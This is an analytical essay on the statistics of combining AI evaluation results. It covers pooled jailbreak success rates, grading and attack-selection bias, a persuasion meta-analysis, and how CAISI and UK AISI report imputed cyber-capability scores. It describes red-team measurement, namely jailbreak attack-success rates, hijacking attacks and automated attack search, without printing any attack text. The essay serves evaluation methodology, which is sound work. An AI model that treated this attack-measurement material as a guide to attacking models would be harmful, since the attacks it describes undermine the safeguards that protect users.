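*M* is the pooled average and *t* is 4.3 for three studies, so the interval is 25% ± 89 points, which is wider than the whole 0–100% scale. Redoing the calculation in log-odds keeps the interval between 0% and 100%, but it still runs from under 1% to about 97%. Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals only with about five or more studies, because with fewer the intervals can be far too wide or too narrow. Even if this interval is inaccurate, results from three labs that disagree this much are a poor guide to what a fourth would find.

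The disagreement is therefore the main finding, and the 25% is close to useless. The handbook lists not pooling as one option, because an average may mislead when results vary considerably. An evaluator would do better to report all three rates and find out why they differ.

Differences in grading are a likely reason that labs' results differ. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers sent a model the same harmful requests several times, without altering them. The success rate was 100% when they checked only for refusal phrases and 50% when a language model graded the answers. Two labs using different grading methods could report 10% and 45% after seeing much the same behaviour.

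The labs may also have chosen which result to publish. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes measuring how far the best version of an attack exceeds the average version, as a share of the best. If a lab tried three versions, got success rates of 10%, 20% and 45%, and published only the 45%, the average would be 25% and the measure would be (45 − 25)/45, or 0.44. The paper also recommends reporting the share of prompts on which at least one version worked. Here that share could be anywhere from 45% to 75%, so the published figure may understate the risk from an attacker who tries all three.

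Unlike medical reviewers, AI evaluators can often rerun the experiment. The three labs could exchange saved answers and grade them all with one judge. If the rates moved close together, the judges had caused the difference. If they didn't, the labs could swap prompts next, and then safeguard settings.

### More prompts, same bias

Running more prompts is often cheap, and it can give one lab far too much influence. If the lab that reported 45% ran nine times as many prompts, its standard error would fall to 1 point and its weight would be nine times as large. The fixed-effect average would jump from 25% to about 40%, even though extra prompts don't correct a lenient judge. The random-effects average would stay at about 25%, because τ² is large enough to make the weights nearly equal.

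Random-effects models don't remove bias either. Deeks and colleagues explain that the random-effects average is right only if the studies' biases balance out, which they consider unlikely. If most labs use judges that overcount successful attacks, the average attack success rate will be too high no matter how many labs contribute results.

Large samples also push up *I*², which measures the share of variation that sampling error doesn't explain. If three labs ran about 11,000 prompts each and found rates of 10%, 11% and 12%, their standard errors would be 0.3 points and *I*² would be 91%, even though the labs agree for most purposes. τ measures the size of the variation, about 1 point here, so it is a better guide than *I*² to whether the disagreement matters.

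### Comparing two models through a third

Medical reviewers usually pool differences between groups rather than the level measured in each group. A drug trial compares treated patients with its own control group, so anything that shifts both groups equally cancels out. The AI equivalent is the difference between two models that one lab tested in the same way.

Network meta-analysis uses the differences between treatments within each trial to compare treatments that no trial has compared directly. In an invented example, two labs report jailbreak success rates for three models.

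| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 | 20% | 10% | not tested |
| Lab 2 | 45% | not tested | 30% |

The 20-point gap between B's 10% and C's 30% may reflect differences between the labs, because Lab 2 also got a much higher rate on A. Its attacks may be stronger, or its judge may be quicker to count an attack as successful. Compared with A in the same lab, B is 10 points lower and C is 15 points lower, which favors C by 5 points. This indirect comparison includes the uncertainty of all four rates. If each rate has a standard error of 3 points, the 5-point difference has a standard error of 6, so neither model is clearly safer.

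Another chapter of the handbook, *Undertaking network meta-analyses* (Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), says reviewers should not pool single groups from different trials and compare them as if they came from one trial. Comparing B's 10% directly with C's 30% is the same mistake.

The choice of scale also affects the comparison. B's odds of a successful attack are 0.44 times A's, and C's are 0.52 times A's, so B does slightly better than C on odds. Deeks and colleagues generally recommend ratios over differences because ratios vary less between medical trials. It isn't clear that this also holds for jailbreak tests.

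An indirect comparison also requires transitivity, meaning the two sets of studies must be similar, on average, in everything that affects the differences they measure. If Lab 1 tested A with its safety filters on and Lab 2 tested it with them off, A is not really a shared model. Ades (2024), in *Twenty years of network meta-analysis*, describes transitivity more strictly, requiring trials to be alike in all respects except the treatments, a standard few pairs of AI labs would meet.

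Chaimani and colleagues also describe transitivity as the requirement that treatments missing from a trial be missing for reasons unrelated to their effects. Lab 2's comparison is therefore suspect if the lab left out B after a bad pilot run.

Harness effects are a threat even when both labs are careful, because a harness that suits one model can hold back another. Evaluators can partly check for these effects if a third lab has tested both B and C, because that lab's direct difference between them should match the indirect one, apart from chance. Chaimani and colleagues call this agreement "coherence".

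### Looking for unpublished studies

Reviewers also worry about unpublished studies. A funnel plot shows each study as a point, with its result on one axis and its standard error on the other. Small studies should scatter widely and large ones should cluster, forming a funnel. If small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished, one corner of the funnel is empty. Egger's test checks whether the plot is lopsided.

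Trim-and-fill goes further and imputes the missing studies. *Do Intervention Programs in Child Care Promote the Quality of Caregiver-Child Interactions?* describes the method as removing the extreme studies that have no counterpart on the other side, then filling in mirror images of them. The reviewer then recalculates the average with the imputed studies included.

Tests for funnel-plot asymmetry rarely suit AI evaluations. Cochrane training material advises reviewers to use them only when there are at least ten studies and the studies differ in size. Labs that run the same benchmark usually ask the same number of questions, so their results lie almost in a line on the plot. If a developer hides a bad jailbreak result, the hidden study may be as large as any it publishes, so its absence would leave no gap among the small studies.

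Trim-and-fill also assumes that all the studies estimate one true effect. *Association between dentition defects and Alzheimer’s disease risk*, a medical review with an *I*² of 97%, warns that the method is unreliable when studies differ that much. The results from the three labs in the example also have an *I*² of 97%.

In medicine, the better remedy is to register trials before they start, which many journals now require. Reviewers can then see which registered trials have no reported results. AI developers could register safety tests in the same way. *ROB-ME* (Page, Sterne and colleagues) also provides a tool for judging how much missing evidence may have biased a meta-analysis.

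### A meta-analysis of persuasion

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) compares how well language models and humans persuade people, which is a safety question because a very persuasive model could be used for manipulation. It covers seven studies, selected from 112 screened records, which had 17,422 participants and provided 12 estimates.

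The meta-analysis measured the difference in persuasiveness between models and humans with Hedges' *g*, which is in standard deviations and is positive if the models were more persuasive. The random-effects average was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so the meta-analysis found no overall difference.

The estimates behind this average vary a lot. *I*² was 76%. If the 12 estimates were equally precise, the reported figures would imply a τ of about 0.11 and a prediction interval from roughly −0.23 to +0.27. A model could then be noticeably less persuasive than people in one setting and noticeably more persuasive in another.

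Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by the model, the topic and whether the conversation was interactive. None of these was significant alone. Together they explained 82% of the variance between studies and reduced *I*² to 36%, but the researchers fitted six coefficients to 12 estimates and warn of overfitting.

The design of the studies makes the coefficients even harder to trust. Every Claude estimate came from an interactive conversation, and every GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 estimate came from a single message. Only GPT-4 had estimates from both formats, from one interactive study on politics and one single-message study on health. The analysis therefore relies on studies of older models to separate the effect of format from that of topic when it estimates a large advantage for interactive conversations (0.49). It also implies that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4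 models, which is hard to believe.

Of the two checks for missing studies, Egger's test found asymmetry (*p* = 0.018), but trim-and-fill added no studies. Hölbling and colleagues conclude that the risk of publication bias is low, which seems too confident, because trim-and-fill is unreliable when studies differ this much and 12 estimates are barely enough for either method. The asymmetry could come from unpublished results or from real differences between small and large studies. *Pharmacists' Willingness to Offer Vaccination Services*, a review with the same combination of results, also favoured causes other than publication bias, but because of the heterogeneity it did not use trim-and-fill to adjust its average.

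The review also covers models that are now old. Its search ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Unlike drug trials, which normally test the same molecule from year to year, studies of "language models" in different years test different systems. Deeks and colleagues accept pooling different drugs when the question is about the whole class. An average over these models can likewise describe the class as researchers had tested it by 2025, but it is weak evidence about how persuasive models are in late 2026.

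### Using results on individual questions

A meta-analysis usually has only an average and a standard error from each study. Evaluators who have results for each question can use mixed models, which estimate several sources of variation at once. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applies these models to AI tests. The report, NIST AI 800-3, comes from the US standards agency that includes CAISI.

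They separate two quantities that a single percentage can stand for. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar questions that the test might have included. If a model attempts *n* questions *K* times each, the sampling variances are

benchmark accuracy: *V*_within / (*nK*)

generalized accuracy: *V*_between / *n* + *V*_within / (*nK*)

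*V*_within measures how inconsistent the model is when it answers the same question repeatedly, and *V*_between measures how much its chance of success varies from question to question. Suppose two models both score 70% on 100 questions. The steady model always gets the same 70 right, while the erratic model has a 70% chance of getting each question right.

| Standard error, in points | Steady model | Erratic model |
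|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy, 1 run | 0 | 4.6 |
| Benchmark accuracy, 10 runs | 0 | 1.4 |
| Generalized accuracy, 1 run | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Generalized accuracy, 10 runs | 4.6 | 1.4 |

Repeating the test makes the erratic model's score more precise, but only new questions would improve the estimate of the steady model's generalized accuracy.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes a similar contrast in real data. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. One task asks about simple tables of penguins, and the other asks whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on each penguin question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more from one penguin question to another, which the equal averages concealed.

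The mixed model resembles the simplest IRT curve but treats each question's difficulty as a random draw. Keller and colleagues fitted mixed models to results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simpler averages and had narrower intervals, but they required more assumptions. Some pairs of AI models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An analyst who pools results from labs that wrote their own questions needs generalized accuracy, because the labs share no fixed benchmark.

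In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) similarly separate noise in repeated agent runs from differences between tasks.

### Partial pooling and HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute has a broader framework for nested data, in which repeated answers belong to questions, questions to benchmarks and benchmarks to domains such as coding. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, use Bayesian models that partially pool results, which means pulling each group's estimate towards the overall average. In a simple version, the size of the pull depends on τ² and the group's standard error:

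estimate = average + [τ² / (τ² + SE²)] × (result − average)

For the three labs, the factor in brackets is 316/325, or 0.97, so the estimate of 10% moves to 10.4% and the estimate of 45% moves to 44.4%. If the labs had run so few prompts that each standard error was 15 points, with τ still at 18, the estimates would move to about 16% and 37%. Partial pooling therefore relies heavily on other groups' data only when a group's own data are imprecise.

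Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate HiBayES on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging all the answers would give about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. HiBayES puts the overall estimate midway between the two domains, at about two thirds, with a much wider interval. This stops the larger test from dominating, but giving coding and reasoning equal weight is also a choice, and the combined estimate doesn't describe the model's accuracy in either domain.

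Their rule for calling two AI models equivalent is riskier, because two models can meet it simply because the evaluator has too little data. They accept equivalence if the narrower of the two models' intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. With a flat prior, a model that passes five of ten safety tasks has an interval of about 23% to 77%, which would contain the narrow interval of almost any well-tested model with a middling score.

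The case for hierarchical models is stronger on stability. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four ways of calculating uncertainty. On an agent test, HiBayES's estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results.

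The *HiBayES* software is designed for logs from Inspect, the institute's testing tool. An analyst with only published averages can't use it to recover the variation between questions.

### Results that are not independent

The pooled standard error of 1.7 points in the three-lab example assumes that the labs' errors are independent. Medical trials usually recruit different patients, but AI labs often use the same public questions. If those questions happen to be unusually easy to refuse, every lab's rate will be too low. With a correlation of 0.8 between the labs' errors, the pooled standard error would be

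3 × √((1 + 2 × 0.8) / 3) ≈ 2.8 points

One lab alone has a standard error of 3, so the other two would add almost no precision. Shared errors also make the labs look more consistent than they are. With the same correlation, chance alone would give an average *Q* of 0.4 instead of 2, so the usual test could miss a real disagreement.

The persuasion review has a milder form of this problem. Five of its seven studies each provided two estimates from separate experiments, which often used the same model and similar materials.

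Shared training data can cause a larger error. If a model has memorized a public benchmark, every lab that runs the benchmark will find the same inflated score. *I*² will be near zero, and pooling will produce a narrow interval around the wrong number. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Hidden data should reduce memorization, but the programme's results will still share questions and scoring, so a mistake in either would affect every model tested.

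## How government reports and leaderboards mark imputed scores

Readers can allow for the extra uncertainty in an imputed score only if they know it is imputed. CAISI used a footnote to mark the 32% it imputed for DeepSeek V4 Pro on a hacking test, both in May 2026 and when it reprinted the figure in July. But neither footnote gives the number of tasks DeepSeek attempted, the reason the run was incomplete or a margin of error.

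CAISI's November 2025 table for Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, needed no such footnotes because it had scores for all seven models on all eight tests.

### The May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI fitted the one-parameter IRT curve to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. The ability estimates are on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task.

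| Model | Overall estimate, with 95% margin | Score on CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 71% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 32% (imputed) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 32% |

GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 460 points, so its odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance, and if DeepSeek has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 has about a 61% chance.

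CAISI also expresses the gap as time. DeepSeek performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, so CAISI estimates that DeepSeek is eight months behind the frontier. If the frontier rose by about 460 points in those eight months, it gained roughly 58 points a month, and DeepSeek's margin of ±28 points corresponds to only about two weeks.

The choice of tests matters much more than that. DeepSeek looked about two months behind on the benchmarks it chose to report. The ±28 covers uncertainty about DeepSeek's ability on CAISI's mix of tests, but not the possibility that another reasonable mix would give a different lag.

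GPT-5.4 mini has no score on ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test in the table. CAISI left the cell blank, which is better than entering a zero for a run that had technical problems. GPT-5.4 mini also has the widest margin of error, probably in part because one of the five domains has no current result. In its cost comparison, CAISI describes this model's overall score as similar to DeepSeek's. The 51-point difference is within the uncertainty, which is about ±54 points if the two errors are independent. But the two scores are based on different sets of tests, and the row of scores has no note about this.

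The published table also covers only four of the 35 models and nine of the 16 benchmarks, or 36 of 560 cells. CAISI doesn't report how many of the other cells have a measured score.

### What the 32% rests on

Readers could judge how wrong the 32% might be if they knew how many of the 285 tasks DeepSeek attempted. The highest and lowest possible scores are 20 points apart if it attempted 80% of them, and 80 points apart if it attempted 20%.

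The reason some tasks are missing also matters. If CAISI picked which tasks to run at random to save money, the partial run is a fair sample. If the missing tasks are ones on which DeepSeek kept running out of time, it would probably have failed most of them, and 32% is too high. IRT's adjustment for difficulty wouldn't fully correct this, because a task can be average for other models but unusually hard for DeepSeek.

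It is also unclear which ability estimate CAISI used to fill in the missing tasks. If it used the overall estimate, DeepSeek's results in mathematics and science helped to produce its hacking score. Readers can get close to the printed 32% without using DeepSeek's hacking results. DeepSeek's overall score lies between those of GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6, which scored 32% and 46% on the hacking test. Interpolating between them on the log-odds scale gives about 35% for DeepSeek. Readers therefore cannot tell from the printed score whether the partial run supplied most of the information or very little.

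This is a problem because CAISI uses the score as evidence. It names CTF-Archive-Diamond as one of the tests on which DeepSeek did worse than the company's own report suggested, without repeating that the score is imputed. If the score is partly a prediction from DeepSeek's general ability, it isn't fully independent evidence that that ability is low.

The eight-month estimate probably doesn't depend much on the 32%. If CAISI fitted the curve only to tasks that models attempted, the imputed score had no effect on the 800. If CAISI entered the imputed results as data, the effect of an error can be estimated roughly from the published scores. Cyber has a fifth of the weight, and the average of *p*(1 − *p*) across the five domains is about 0.17. An error of 10 points in the cyber score would then shift DeepSeek's ability by

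0.2 × 0.10 / 0.17 ≈ 0.12 in log-odds, or about 20 points on CAISI's scale.

The true shift could be twice as large, or 40 points, because tasks within a test differ in difficulty, which makes the estimate more sensitive. That would still be small compared with a gap of 460 points.

### A measured comparison from the UK

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own hacking tasks, which provides a partial check. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 of the institute's 96 tasks to include older models. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

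On separate tasks, DeepSeek did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. It did worse on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, where it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model was seven months older than DeepSeek and was not at the cyber frontier even when it came out. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than separate tasks.

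These results support the order of the models but can't confirm the 32%, since the tasks and budgets differ from CAISI's. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the 70 tasks, and CAISI reached the same conclusion from its own cyber tests. DeepSeek ranked below GLM-5.2 in both institutes' results.

UK AISI also found that DeepSeek occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, and got round the refusals by retrying. Counting the refusals as failures would have lowered the score, and leaving them out would have made the run incomplete. Evaluators should therefore explain in a footnote how they treated refusals.

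### The same figure in July

In its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI added standard errors to its table of scores. GLM-5.2 scored 39.3 ± 2.9 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, and the three US models have similar standard errors. DeepSeek's entry is "32", with a footnote mark but no standard error or decimal place.

Even a complete run would have had a standard error of about 2.8 points. An imputed score should normally have a larger standard error, which one would calculate using Rubin's rule for multiple imputation.

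The missing margin of error affects the comparison between the two Chinese models. GLM-5.2 leads by 7.3 points. If DeepSeek had completed the test, the standard error of that difference would be about 4 points, and the 95% interval would run from just below zero to about 15. With an imputed score, the interval should be wider. Both models faced the same tasks, so an analyst with the result for each task could compare them more precisely. CAISI is appropriately cautious in saying that GLM-5.2 "probably" had the highest cyber capability of any open-weight model at its release.

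DeepSeek also has no score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Its place on CAISI's separate cyber scale therefore depends on the incomplete run and on any older cyber tests it took. CAISI doesn't list those results.

CAISI merges only capability scores. It reports hijacking and safeguard results in separate sections and calls GLM-5.2's performance on them "mixed". None of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed US ones. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. An average of these results would be of little use to anyone deciding what precautions to take.

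CAISI's hijacking test also avoids a bias that affects many "best attack" figures. For each model, CAISI chose the strongest attack on one set of scenarios and measured its success rate on another. Using the same scenarios for both would have favoured attacks that did well there by chance.

### One test for all of cyber ability

Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it on the same kind of cyber scale as the other models, using only its ExploitBench results. The institutes explain that Kimi K3's interval is wider because it comes from one test with 41 tasks, while the other models' estimates come from more tasks in more areas of hacking.

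The wider interval accounts for the small number of tasks, but not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is better or worse at other kinds of hacking than at building exploits. The one-parameter curve assumes a single ability for every task, so it treats 41 exploit tasks as a small sample of hacking in general.

CAISI's own results from earlier that month show how far this assumption can be from the truth.

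| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |

GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.8 by 2.6 points on ExploitBench and 22 on CTF-Archive-Diamond. If we treat each test as one large question, those leads correspond to about 19 and 162 points on CAISI's ability scale. An analyst with only the ExploitBench scores would conclude that the two models were nearly equal at hacking.

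Variation between tests poses the same problem here as variation between labs does in a meta-analysis. The full uncertainty is the sampling error plus the variation between tests, which nobody can estimate for a model that has taken only one test. The institutes could estimate that variation from models that have taken several tests and add it to Kimi K3's interval. Or they could label the estimate "exploit development" instead of "overall cyber capability", which would require no extra calculation.

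Other evidence in the assessment supports the ranking, though it didn't enter the estimate. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. It seems safe to conclude that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 and well behind the frontier, but its exact position between them is much less certain.

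### Two scores for GLM-5.2

CAISI gave GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 21.4% in its July report. UK AISI and CAISI gave it as 24% in their Kimi K3 assessment, published later that month. Neither document explains the difference.

The ExploitBench settings may have changed between reports. For the first report, CAISI used a harness tuned to resemble the benchmark's public version, turned on a feature called AutoNudge and allowed 300 messages per task. The Kimi K3 assessment doesn't list its settings, so readers can't check whether they were the same.

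Chance is another possible explanation. ExploitBench awards up to 16 flags per task for stages of an attack, such as crashing the program or taking control of it, for a maximum of 656 flags across 41 tasks. CAISI gives the 21.4% a standard error of 0.9 points, which matches the result of treating the flags from three runs as 1,968 independent results. The standard errors for the other three models fit the same calculation.

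If the 24% came from a single run, its standard error by the same method would be about 1.7 points. The 2.6-point difference between the scores would be about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. The real run-to-run variation is probably larger, because the flags aren't independent. A model that gets stuck early in a task also misses all the later flags.

The difference between GLM-5.2's two scores is small, but it can distort a table that mixes the two sources. Kimi K3 scored 32%, 8 points above GLM-5.2 in the same assessment. Using GLM-5.2's score from the earlier report would increase that lead to 10.6 points, about a third larger. Labeling scores only as measured or imputed wouldn't prevent this mistake, because both GLM-5.2 scores were measured.

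### Was CAISI right to impute?

CAISI had reasonable grounds for filling in DeepSeek's hacking score. CTF-Archive-Diamond was the only cyber test in the May table, so a blank would have left readers with no cyber result for DeepSeek, the subject of the report. A zero would have made a capable model look harmless. CAISI based its estimate on a partial run, which produces the most trustworthy kind of imputed score.

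The rest of CAISI's method makes the scores in its tables more comparable than those in most public tables. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't select tests that made DeepSeek look weak. It included two tests with non-public tasks, which developers are less likely to have trained on. It controlled the harness and token budget, and ran the open-weight models on its own servers.

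The weakness is in the reporting, which omits the size of the partial run, the reason for it and a margin of error. All three would fit in the existing footnote. CAISI must already have the size and the reason, and it can calculate the margin of error.

The method also lacks a full public description. In May CAISI said that it planned to publish a more detailed account soon. It has since published assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, the last on September 17, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The detailed account is not among the items in NIST's list of the center's news. (CAISI now has a longer name, which appears in the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.)

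### How labels get lost

A footnote is easy to lose when someone copies a table. A spreadsheet can't calculate with "32***", so an analyst will usually delete the asterisks. The symbols also differ between CAISI's two reports. In the May table, three asterisks mark the imputed score and two mark an unusual way of averaging ARC-AGI-2 results. In the July table, two asterisks mark the imputed score. Someone who combined the tables but kept only one set of footnotes would attach the wrong explanation to one of the scores.

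Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, labelled some models' index scores on its website as "Estimate" and said that an independent evaluation was still to come. An analyst who downloaded the scores to study trends over time found that the company's data feed didn't clearly identify the estimates. The analyst couldn't tell how the company had produced them and kept them in the analysis.

Most of the estimates were probably for older models, and early points help set a trend's slope. A reader objected that this part of the trend came from an unknown source. The analyst replied that the results looked similar with only models from July 2024 onwards, most of which the company had tested itself. This check is useful, but the analyst had to use the release date as a rough substitute for a label that the company already had.

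Losing the label does more damage when the next user fits a statistical model to the data. A method like BenchPress would treat the estimate as a measured score. If the estimate came from a similar method, scores would then appear more predictable than they really are.

### What the disclosure rules cover

US guidance on reporting test results is still developing. In January 2026, CAISI asked for comments on a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. The part on reporting would be a natural place for a rule about imputed scores.

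The NAAIMES guidance, from the international network of testing bodies, does not cover safeguard tests, tests of how models tend to behave, or the interpretation of results. But one of its recommendations would help with the two GLM-5.2 scores. Under it, evaluators who refine a test as they go should record what they changed, why, and how the results changed.

NAAIMES also points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible. To reproduce an imputed score, an outsider needs the results of the partial run, the other models' results and the details of the fit, not just a footnote with the words "imputed via IRT".

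NIST AI 800-3, the report by Keller and colleagues, argues for an explicit statistical model of test results. For the July table, that would mean stating whether a margin such as ±0.9 covers only variation between repeated runs of the same 41 tasks or also variation from the choice of tasks.

*Every Eval Ever*, the common format for storing results, keeps the details of a test run together with the score, so they are less likely to be lost when someone copies the data. It can't supply details that the original evaluator never published.

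Health statistics offer a stricter example. International estimates of maternal deaths, for instance, combine surveys and official records with predictions for countries that have little data. Under the GATHER statement, a 2016 checklist for publishing such estimates, researchers should describe their data sources, share the inputs in a usable format, explain how to get the computer code, and state which sources of uncertainty their intervals include and which they leave out. The last item is most relevant to Kimi K3, whose interval accounts for the small number of tasks but not the missing kinds of hacking.

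### What a mixed table should show

A table that combines measured and imputed scores needs a few more columns than a leaderboard usually has. It should use separate columns rather than symbols attached to the scores, because symbols are easily lost.

- **Origin.** Whether the score is measured, self-reported, imputed from a partial run or imputed without a run.
- **Coverage.** How many tasks the model attempted, out of how many, and how the evaluator chose them.
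- **Margin.** The uncertainty in the score, including uncertainty about missing tasks, with a note of what it leaves out.
- **Reason for any gap.** For example a crash, the cost, a lack of access or a developer's decision not to publish.
- **Test conditions.** The date, harness, budget, safeguard settings and judge.

Four cells from CAISI's two reports show how much of this is already public.

| Cell | Origin | Tasks attempted | Standard error | Reason for gap |
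|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 on CTF-Archive-Diamond | Measured | 285 of 285 | 2.9 points | No gap |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on CTF-Archive-Diamond | Imputed from a partial run | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on ExploitBench | No score | Not given | None | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini on ARC-AGI-2 | No score | Not given | None | Technical issues |

An overall estimate needs its own entries showing how many tests and domains it rests on for each model and whether the fit used any imputed scores. The evaluator should also recalculate the main conclusion without the imputed scores. For DeepSeek, that would mean fitting the scale once with the partial hacking run and once with no hacking results, then reporting both lags in months.
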